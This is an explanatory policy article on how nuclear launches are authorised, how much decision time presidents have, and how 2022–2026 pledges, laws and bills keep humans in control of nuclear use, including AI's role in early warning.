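# Human authorisation of nuclear launches and the decision time that de-alerting would add

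## How a nuclear launch is decided, minute by minute

Nuclear launch authorisation is the procedure a state uses to decide whether to fire its nuclear weapons and to send the order to the crews who operate them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Several have promised that a person, not a machine, will make the decision, and a law, policy or pledge that says so is called a human-decision rule. The United States and Russia also keep part of their arsenals ready to launch within minutes of an order, so the person who decides may have only minutes to judge whether a report of attack is true.

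Critics of this readiness propose de-alerting, a reversible change to weapons or procedures that lengthens the time between an order and a launch. They hope that slower weapons would give leaders longer to think. Whether they would depends on how the minutes before a launch are used now. In the American procedure, which outsiders know best, most of those minutes are taken up by things other than thinking.

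### Three dangers that share a name

People use the phrase "accidental nuclear war" for at least three different events. In an accidental launch, machinery or handling fails and a missile leaves without anyone choosing to fire it. In an unauthorised launch, someone without the right to fire a missile does so, such as a crew, a rogue commander or an intruder in the communications network. In a deliberate launch on a false warning, a leader with full authority orders a strike because sensors have reported an attack that is not happening. Working locks and genuine codes do not prevent this third kind of launch, because the order is properly authorised.

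A safeguard against one kind of unwanted launch can be useless against another. During the Cold War the United States introduced permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon. It also aims its missiles at open ocean in peacetime, so that a missile launched by accident would fall into the sea. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, think that precaution is worthwhile but adds little safety, because they consider such an accident extremely unlikely. Neither measure would stop a president who believes a false report from launching, since a valid order includes the unlock codes and the real targets.

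A rule that a human must authorise any launch has a similar gap, because a president who launches on a false warning has still obeyed it. The rule helps only if the president has enough time and information to notice that the warning is wrong.

Writers on automated weapons distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot fire unless a person selects the target and authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. American launch procedure has people in the loop at several points, from the warning analysts to the president to the missile crews. Artificial intelligence so far seems to do mainly support jobs in nuclear command systems, such as predicting maintenance, which is the working assumption in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

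### Why a state would fire before it is hit

Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land, with American ones based in underground silos, and take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) can be fired from much closer to their targets and arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The alert force consists of the weapons that crews can launch within minutes of an order.

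Missile silos are fixed, and an enemy knows where they are. A state that detects missiles heading for its silos can ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, or it can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. (US documents usually call this "launch under attack".) Launching on warning saves the silo missiles from destruction, but the state must act on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

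Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, dates the option of launching before enemy warheads arrive to the early 1970s, when American satellites first became able to detect a missile's hot plume within a minute of lift-off. The Soviet Union caught up in the early 1980s. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer in Montana who became a scholar and a critic of this posture, describes a long-standing split between stated US policy and what the military prepared for. The stated policy was to absorb the first wave and then retaliate. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that commanders never accepted this at the operational level and built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

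Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack and send launch orders. Blair argues that during the Cold War a few dozen well-aimed Soviet warheads could have wrecked the American network, leaving many weapons intact but nobody able to order their use. He thinks the network's ability to survive an attack is still in doubt.

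Congress later asked for a study of how to give the president more time, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) defended the ability to launch promptly. They argued that an adversary who knows the United States can do so finds an attack harder to plan and is less likely to try one. They granted that haste raises the risk of miscalculation, but recommended earlier warning, better-rehearsed advisers and sturdier communications rather than giving up the option. Blair counters that launch on warning is most dangerous at the moment it would matter, because leaders on the brink of war already expect an attack and so are inclined to believe an alarm.

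### From satellite to silo

Blair reconstructs the American sequence minute by minute for a Russian attack with ICBMs alone. His timeline is unofficial, and he wants the United States to abandon the practice it describes. He had talked at length with many generals who held top nuclear posts.

Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the rising missiles and send the data to several command posts, including NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the Pentagon's war room. Warning crews then have until minute 4 to rate their confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high.

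A 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, gives some idea of what the crews do in those three minutes. Hayes (2026) examines the released text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Crews must first distinguish a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. They then use the missile's location and heading to work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Finally, they notify the command centres. The military can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but the instruction's drafters conceded that no adjustment would eliminate anomalous reports.

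Partly for that reason, the military wants two different kinds of sensor to detect an attack, a requirement it calls dual phenomenology. One kind is the satellites, and the other is a set of large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain. In Blair's sequence, the radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15. So the crews' first statement of confidence rests on satellite evidence, and the radar confirmation arrives while the president is already deliberating.

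If the confidence is medium or high, officers spend minutes 4 to 9 reaching the president and connecting whichever advisers they can find. At minute 9 the duty officer in the war room, a one-star officer or sometimes a colonel, begins a one-minute briefing. The officer must describe the threat, the options for responding and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend a course, while a military aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. The president then has until minute 17 to decide, which is seven minutes on the chart. Elsewhere in the article Blair writes "roughly six", the number Ronald Reagan also complained of.

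A president who decides to fire tells the war room which option to carry out. Its staff ask the president for proof of identity from a set of "Gold Codes". By minute 20, they have drafted and sent an order about half the length of a tweet, containing the launch time, the chosen option and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews check the message against their own codes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals by minute 22. The silo missiles launch in a preset, staggered salvo that lasts five minutes. The last one launches at minute 27, when the first Russian warheads begin to land in Blair's timeline.

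### Who may give the order

In the United States the president alone decides, and nobody has a veto. Blair calls this the prevailing view among experts, and Chambers and colleagues assumed it when they wrote that procedures should go on supporting the president's "sole decision-making authority". The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior figures may join the emergency call. Some have failed to join in time, in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Federal law places the defence secretary between the president and the commanders unless the president directs otherwise, but the launch procedure skips the secretary.

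Reformers want more people involved in the decision. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that a president consult the secretaries of defence and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of STRATCOM and the attorney general before using a nuclear weapon. When responding to an attack, though, the president would consult them only if there were time, and Blair's timeline leaves barely enough.

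The military has always held the codes that make a launch order valid. The president's Gold Codes only prove who is speaking. During the Cold War, this arrangement allowed senior commanders to order nuclear strikes if an attack had killed or cut off the national leadership, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan had authorised them to do. Bill Clinton withdrew that permission in about 1993 but left the codes with the military. Blair thinks their dispersal creates an opening for an unauthorised launch, because a crew that receives a correctly coded message cannot tell whether the president authorised it.

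Putting nuclear forces on alert takes less authority than ordering a launch. One night during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Henry Kissinger and a few other officials raised the alert level of US forces worldwide while Richard Nixon slept. Blair was on duty in Montana, where he and his crewmate took out their launch keys and waited for an order.

### The arithmetic

In 2012 a commission convened by Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, published a shorter list of figures. It gave warning crews three minutes to assess the data, commanders as little as 30 seconds to brief the president, and the president at most 12 minutes to decide. Silo crews would need two minutes to fire and submarine crews 12. Two of the commission's members, the retired general and former STRATCOM commander James Cartwright and the diplomat Thomas Pickering, repeated the 12-minute maximum in testimony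 printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examining the Proper Size of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2013).

| Step | Blair's clock (minutes after Russian launch) | Minutes used | Global Zero commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 0–1 | 1 | – |
| Crews assess the warning | 1–4 | 3 | 3 |
| Officers reach the president and convene the call | 4–9 | 5 | – |
| Briefing | 9–10 | 1 | 0.5 or more |
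| **President decides** | **10–17** | **7** | **12 at most** |
| Proof of identity and handover | 17–18 | 1 | – |
| War room drafts and sends the order | 18–20 | 2 | – |
| Crews verify, unlock and send launch signals | 20–22 | 2 | 2 (silos), 12 (submarines) |
| Staggered salvo leaves the silos | 22–27 | 5 | – |

Decision time is the time a leader has after hearing of an apparent attack and before some option disappears. If the option is to fire the silo missiles before they are hit, then:

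decision time = flight time − time taken by every other step

For a 30-minute ICBM flight, the commission's figures of three minutes for assessment, half a minute for the briefing and two minutes for the silo crews leave 24.5 minutes for the decision. That is about double the commission's own ceiling, which leaves about 12 minutes unexplained. Other steps in Blair's timetable could account for them: detection (one minute), convening the call (five), authentication and handover (one), drafting and sending the order (two) and the salvo (five). These steps add 14 minutes. With a full minute allowed for the briefing, everything other than deciding then takes 20 minutes, leaving the president 10.

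Ten minutes is also the maximum in Blair's estimate, as reported by The Japan Times (2017). His timetable gives seven because the first warheads land at minute 27 rather than minute 30. The published figures seem to range from six minutes to 12 largely because writers count different overheads and end the count at different points. The crews' times vary for a similar reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015) gives five minutes for silo missiles rather than two, but it starts counting at the president's decision. Blair's first missiles also leave five minutes after the decision.

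This schedule has no spare time. If the crews took eight minutes to assess a warning, as they did in two Cold War false alarms, the president would have two minutes instead of seven.

If an SLBM arrives in 12 minutes, the commission's three figures leave 6.5 minutes for a decision, which seems tight but possible. Blair's full list of steps takes 20 minutes without counting the decision, eight minutes longer than the missile's flight. Skipping the conference and having an officer telephone the president directly would save five minutes, and launching all the missiles at once would save another five, which would leave two minutes to decide. Blair concludes that the short flight of missiles from submarines near the coast would rule out launch on warning. Cruise missiles fired from the same waters might give no warning at all.

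An SLBM might be aimed at Washington instead of the silos. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. The president would then only have to get the order out before the capital was hit, and the missiles could launch later. By Blair's figures, getting the order out takes 13 minutes even with no time for deliberation, which is one minute more than the flight allows, so the decision would fall to a successor.

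The formula subtracts launch delay, the time from an order to the moment the missile can leave. As long as a leader still means to fire before the incoming warheads land, a longer launch delay leaves less time to decide. De-alerting can add decision time only by ending the race to fire before impact.

### Why submarines are different

A missile submarine on patrol is hidden, so an enemy cannot destroy it in the first half-hour. Its missiles can still be used after the incoming warheads land, so the warheads' arrival sets no deadline for deciding whether to launch them. In Blair's timetable, American submarines open fire between minutes 35 and 40, some time after the first Russian warheads have exploded.

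The deadline for a launch decision comes from the missiles in silos, which was one of Cartwright and Pickering's arguments for scrapping the Minuteman, the American ICBM, altogether. The Global Zero commission reported that a submarine crew needs 12 minutes to launch, while Cartwright and Pickering told the Senate 15, but the difference hardly matters to the deadline. They added that the commission had found no scenario in which firing submarine missiles promptly met an evident need.

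According to Cartwright and Pickering, a president who released the silo-based Minuteman force would have to release submarine missiles too, because the major attack options in American war plans need both to cover their targets. The deadline for launching the silo missiles can therefore become the deadline for the submarine missiles as well.

The other complication is that submarine crews need an order to launch. Blair thinks the boats could endure for days, weeks or months, but that the command network would probably collapse within minutes, or hours at most. Chambers and colleagues are more optimistic and call the US nuclear posture "highly survivable". But they also list a president's loss of contact with the forces as a possible source of time pressure, and one of their main recommendations is to ensure that communications survive. Outsiders cannot settle how robust the network is, because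 the details are secret. If Blair is right, a president relying on submarines would still have limited time to order a launch, though better communications could extend it.

### Who can launch within minutes in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide were on ballistic missiles at high operational alert. Nearly all were American or Russian. Britain and France kept smaller numbers on alert, and China and India may have begun to do so occasionally.

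If every silo missile is ready, American crews could launch roughly 760 to 850 warheads within minutes. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with one warhead. The navy has 14 missile submarines, which carry about 90 warheads each on average, and eight to ten are usually at sea. Four or five of those at sea are thought to be on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and the others could reach full alert in hours or days. Bombers add nothing to the total because George H. W. Bush took them off alert in 1991, and they do not normally carry nuclear weapons.

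*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles. It reports that the missiles in silos and aboard submarines remain on alert, ready to launch within minutes. Russian officials have claimed that their land-based missiles can launch within tens of seconds, but the Union of Concerned Scientists could not say whether that was an exaggeration. Outside analysts think the warheads for Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons stay in central storage, although Vladimir Putin spoke in December 2024 of keeping those forces on "constant alert" as well.

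Launch authority appears to be less concentrated in one person in Russia than in the United States. Putin, the defence minister Andrey Belousov and the chief of the general staff Valery Gerasimov are believed to be the only people with the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and one of the other two must co-sign Putin's order. The doctrine that Russia published in 2024 lists circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, starting with "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian or allied territory. This condition can be met before any warhead explodes, so it leaves room for launch on warning, though much depends on what Russia counts as "reliable".

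These estimates deserve some caution. The same two researchers lead all three counts, so agreement between the counts is not independent confirmation. New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow used to exchange figures on their deployed forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped supplying its numbers well before that. The one recent official check came in March 2026, when STRATCOM's commander put the Russian stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, against the researchers' 4,400. That figure covers every warhead Russia could use, not just those it keeps on alert.

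China's posture is changing the most. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a launch within minutes impossible. Kristensen and Korda think it still stores the vast majority of its roughly 620 warheads that way. They say, with considerable uncertainty, that up to 34 may now be on deployed missiles. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, but nobody has produced public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

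The Pentagon has said since 2022 that China is putting into practice what it calls an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning. According to Kristensen and Korda's summary of the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming ICBM within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. That is about as fast as the American crews Blair describes. Large ground radars could probably then confirm the attack, which would give China the same two-sensor check that the United States and Russia use. Chinese missile units also practise firing before enemy missiles can hit their positions.

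In November 2025, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is compatible with the new posture only if every warning is true, because a Chinese launch on a false warning would be first use, even if China's leaders believed the warning.

### The quarrel over "hair-trigger"

Critics call this "hair-trigger alert". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, applies the phrase to any missile that crews can launch within minutes of a decision. Cartwright and Pickering used it to describe how each country stays ready because the other does.

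Brown and Lewis recall that George W. Bush said as a candidate in 2000 that the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status", but his administration's review two years later concluded that American forces were not on hair trigger. Barack Obama promised as a candidate in 2007 to work with Russia on taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, but his 2010 review kept the alert posture as it was.

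STRATCOM rejects the term "hair trigger" and prefers "day-to-day alert". In a written reply to the magazine *Arms Control Today* in 2007, it objected that the phrase leaves out the "safeguards, deliberate actions, and procedures" that any use of nuclear weapons requires. Brown and Lewis regard "hair trigger" as a subjective judgement about how the risk of a mistaken launch compares with the benefit of having forces ready. That seems right, because people who use the term and people who reject it hardly disagree about how many minutes are involved.

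Chambers and colleagues disagree with Blair about what this timeline implies. "Hair trigger" suggests a weapon that goes off at a touch, which is unfair as a description of accidental or unauthorised launch, because a missile leaves its silo only after several people have taken several deliberate steps with the right codes. But those codes and checks establish only that an order is genuine. They don't test whether the warning behind it was true. Officials can fairly reply that no procedure obliges a president to fire, and Chambers and colleagues stress that declining is always an option. Blair replies that in exercises, the people standing in for the president still complain that the process "jams" them into deciding too early and on too little information.

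## What the rules requiring a human decision say

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the wording of these promises and has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

The launch procedure has five steps: warning, advice, authorisation, transmission and firing. The promises cover different parts of it. A false alarm arises at the warning step, so a rule that covers only authorisation relies on the leader to catch the mistake.

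The existing rules also differ in how strongly they bind governments, and nearly all of them are policies or pledges rather than laws. A law binds a government until the legislature changes it. A government sets a policy for itself, and the next government can rewrite it. A pledge is a statement to other states, and a state that breaks one risks little beyond embarrassment.

### The wording, step by step

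Western governments made the broadest promises in 2022. That August, the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire the weapons. The three governments pledged to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Biden administration adopted nearly the same wording as policy that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear strategy, but replaced "human control and involvement" with "a human 'in the loop'". "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers transmission and firing. Both texts presuppose that a person makes the decision itself.

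"Involvement" is the looser term, since a person who can only interrupt a machine is also involved. But "in the loop" is also hard to apply, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition is about selecting and attacking targets. That is clear enough for firing a missile, but informing a president involves no attack, so the definition doesn't specify what the person in that loop has to do. Nor has anyone settled which actions are "critical". If software discards most of the satellite data before an analyst looks at the rest, that might or might not count as a critical action.

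In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed the promise in its national report to the next NPT review conference, pledging that "in all cases" a human would be "in the loop" for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "In all cases" sounds firmer than the 2022 text, but the new version omits the phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the old wording required a person at every critical action, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. No later review has clarified the change because, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, the administration decided against a full posture review involving several agencies.

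Congress has put one version of the principle into law, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is presumably something a person must do before the launch can go ahead, so failing to stop a machine would not count. The section also protects the checking of messages from command authorities, which is part of transmitting an order.

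Section 1638 has no comparable rule for warning and advice. In it, Congress welcomed AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning networks, but asked for "particular care" that AI not expose critical weapons to compromise. The section is law, but its operative part is a statement of policy that does not prohibit any specific act or set a penalty.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 paper because it covers only authorisation. It matters mostly because two rivals made it jointly, whereas the 2022 paper came from three allies.

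China's own white paper on arms control, published a year later, calls for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems". The stated aim is "to prevent unauthorized actions", which covers a launch by a rogue crew or a malfunctioning weapon, but not a properly authorised launch on a false warning.

India and Pakistan have also mostly limited their statements to the decision to use nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it. Pakistan has gone further by endorsing the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit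 on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the "informing and executing" wording. The United States, Britain and France also endorsed the *Blueprint*.

In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control", the phrase Pakistan supports, into international agreements because, it said, the term has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" for the same reason, along with several other terms, including "traceability" and "explainability". Russia did call human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, and it accepted that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force.

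Russia has a point about definitions, but its own language is no more exact than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has never clearly defined the phrase. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, read here in an unofficial machine translation, Russia assures other states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. "The field of nuclear weapons" could cover all five steps, and "a decisive role" could leave a machine a large part in any of them.

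The table gives a literal reading of each text. "Assumed" means that the drafters took a human decision for granted without requiring one.

| Text | Kind | Warning and advice | Authorisation | Transmission and firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Pledge | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Policy | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Pledge | No | Yes | No |
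| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Law that states a policy | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Policy | Unclear | Yes | Yes, for "relevant" weapons |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Pledge | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistani submission to the UN | Pledge | No | Yes | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Pledge restating policy | Yes, but perhaps not every action | Assumed | Yes, but perhaps not every action |
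| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Pledge | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

### A machine that supplies the whole picture

Suppose a country installs one program to handle every step before the president's decision. The program receives the satellite data, discards what it classifies as solar glare, counts 40 missiles heading for the country and rates its confidence as high. An officer sees a map, a number and a button marked "confirm", and presses the button. When the radar data arrive, the same program interprets them and reports that they match the satellite data. It then ranks the possible responses and drafts a one-minute briefing, which the duty officer reads aloud to the president.

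The president hears that two kinds of sensor have detected an attack and that the military recommends a particular option. The president chooses that option and proves their identity. Staff write and send the order, and crews check it and turn their keys. People have acted at every stage, and several of them could have refused.

Suppose there were no missiles, and the program misread the satellite data and then interpreted the radar data to fit that mistake. The president's two confirmations would both have come from the same software, and everyone in the chain would have seen only evidence that the software had already selected and labelled.

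This arrangement would honour the Biden–Xi statement and the Indian one, because a human being made the decision. It would comply with section 1638, because people carried out the order by positive actions. The 2022 posture review is the hardest to satisfy, since it requires a human in the loop for informing the president. Yet a government lawyer could point to the officer who pressed the button and the officer who read out the briefing. A critic would have to show that neither was really in the loop, and the official definition would be no help. (Whether such an officer would ever challenge the screen depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.)

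Supporters of section 1638 describe it in terms that fit this imaginary system rather well. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the "final authorization". Encode considers this a success, and it is one for preventing an automatic launch, but the provision does much less to guard against a launch ordered by a misinformed president.

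Real warning systems may be nowhere near this. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has so far mainly done support jobs in nuclear command. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces went further, calling AI and machine learning "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and saying they help interpret "vast data streams". STRATCOM has a great deal of data unrelated to missile warning, so the remark does not establish that AI assesses alarms. Daryl Kimball quotes it in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech in which he warned that faster processing could weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and of the plans behind them, which set the options a president can choose from.

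### Attempts at a binding ban

In 2023 four members of Congress from both parties tried to write the principle into law. Their Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred the federal government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select its target, with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control".

The bill did not pass, though some accounts say it did. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), lists only the introduction of each version, in the House on 26 April with five Republican and 20 Democratic co-sponsors, and in the Senate on 1 May. The House bill then went to the armed services and foreign affairs committees, according to LegiScan's *US SB1394* (2023), and AGORA now classes the proposal as defunct. Those accounts may have confused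 the bill with section 1638, which did become law and which two of the bill's sponsors, Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, also championed.

Several senators tried again in 2026, and each draft covers a different step. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S.4113) on 17 March. It would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on other autonomous weapons but not this ban. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Slotkin's office, justifies the ban by saying that the decision to launch should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". That reason concerns authorisation, but the ban concerns execution. Read literally, the ban would let a program make the decision as long as people carried it out, though Slotkin plainly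 doesn't intend that.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, has the opposite gap. It would bar the use of "autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for "the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon", but would still allow machines to transmit the order and fire the weapon once the president has decided. Section 1638 would still discourage that. The bill's wording is better in one respect, because "autonomy" might also cover a crude automatic trigger that nobody would call artificial intelligence.

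Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, goes further. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from her office, describes it as a ban on using AI "to target or launch" nuclear weapons. A ban on targeting would affect the advice step, since the options officers give a president are largely choices among sets of targets.

These proposals have advanced through the annual defence bill. Slotkin expected its base text to include her limits, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, and took that as a sign of bipartisan agreement. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee mostly followed the Coons–Reed bill and left out Gillibrand's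 ban on targeting, the Arms Control Association reported.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported a House provision that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. Guidelines are weaker than a prohibition, and the provision applies to force in general, not specifically to nuclear launches. But it covers AI that influences a decision without making it, which the bans on AI making or executing decisions do not.

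The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text agreed by negotiators on 8 December 2026. The nuclear ban can become law through the defence bill only if it is in that text and the text is enacted. The separate Slotkin and Gillibrand bills remain proposals.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the resolution, which Mexico had proposed, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. Those systems include the sensors and communication links, so the demand is as broad as the Western formula of 2022. Resolutions of this kind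 do not bind states.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight states that opposed the draft in committee: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control of their own nuclear weapons.

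The American reasons for opposing the nuclear resolution are the easiest to find, though they concern a wider resolution on AI in the military that the Assembly also voted on. The US delegation complained that the wider resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the vote against the nuclear resolution as consistent with that outlook.

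Dislike of AI rules cannot fully explain the votes of the other opponents. The wider resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France did not vote against it, so they opposed something specific to the nuclear text. RSIS connects the vote with long-running concerns about regulating how nuclear-armed states use their weapons. The wording may also have contributed, because the UN General Assembly opened the resolution by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and made its demand "pending the total elimination" of them. Governments that intend to keep their arsenals could dislike that framing and still agree about human control.

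RSIS still thinks the resolution is useful because it gives states a platform to discuss what people should do in command systems that include AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more guarded. It calls the resolution a cautious step and says that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit its effect.

### Why outsiders can hardly check

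Compliance with a human-decision rule is harder to check than missile silos and their contents, because there is little for satellites to photograph or inspectors to count. An inspector who visited the imaginary warning centre would see officers at their consoles, just as in a centre where officers examine the raw data. The two centres differ in their software and in how much time and information the officers have to question it. The host could also show inspectors one version of a program and install another after they left.

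States also have a sound reason to refuse such a visit, because anyone who learns how a warning system tells real missiles from noise learns something about how to fool it. An inspector would also need an agreed standard, and none exists. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle.

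Supporters still think the promises are worth having. The association calls them "meaningful first steps". Slotkin's office argues that some military decisions are too consequential for machines, however good they become, and a public rule settles that question before a contractor offers a system that seems to perform better than people. Promises can also start discussions between states. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only human beings can authorise nuclear use, and it paired this with a call for talks with Russia and China about how AI affects stability in a crisis.

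The promise is probably easy to make, because few leaders want to hand their most important power to a machine. That makes it more believable, but it also means the promise changes less behaviour. It would be hardest to accept for a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter, a system for partly automating retaliation.

### What operational safeguards would add

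The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Gillibrand's bill shows what these might look like inside one country. Under the bill, the defence secretary could designate any use of AI "relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" as high-consequence. Before the Pentagon deployed a designated system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had met a series of requirements. The department would have to test the system under realistic conditions, with an adversary's interference where feasible, and document its known limits and ways of failing. It would also have to keep logs, prepare a fallback and train operators to override the system.

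In the case of the imaginary warning program, logs would let investigators reconstruct the mistake, but only afterwards. An override would help only once somebody suspected an error. Testing might expose the weakness beforehand, if the testers thought of the right conditions. The bill's most relevant requirement for a false warning is that the accountable person have the information needed to understand the basis for the machine's output. An officer who could see that the radar verdict depended on the satellite verdict would have grounds for doubt. But this explanation is required only "to the extent technically feasible", which could excuse the systems that are hardest to understand. The bill also calls for a procedure for escalating doubts and anomalies for human review.

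Gillibrand would also require the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI, with a summary of the tests and the names of the responsible decision-makers. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment. Legislators with security clearances could then check whether the Pentagon was following the rule, but foreign governments would still have to rely on American assurances.

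The Senate committee's draft has similar provisions. It would require systems to allow manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data and record the logic of target selection. It would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems, although the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

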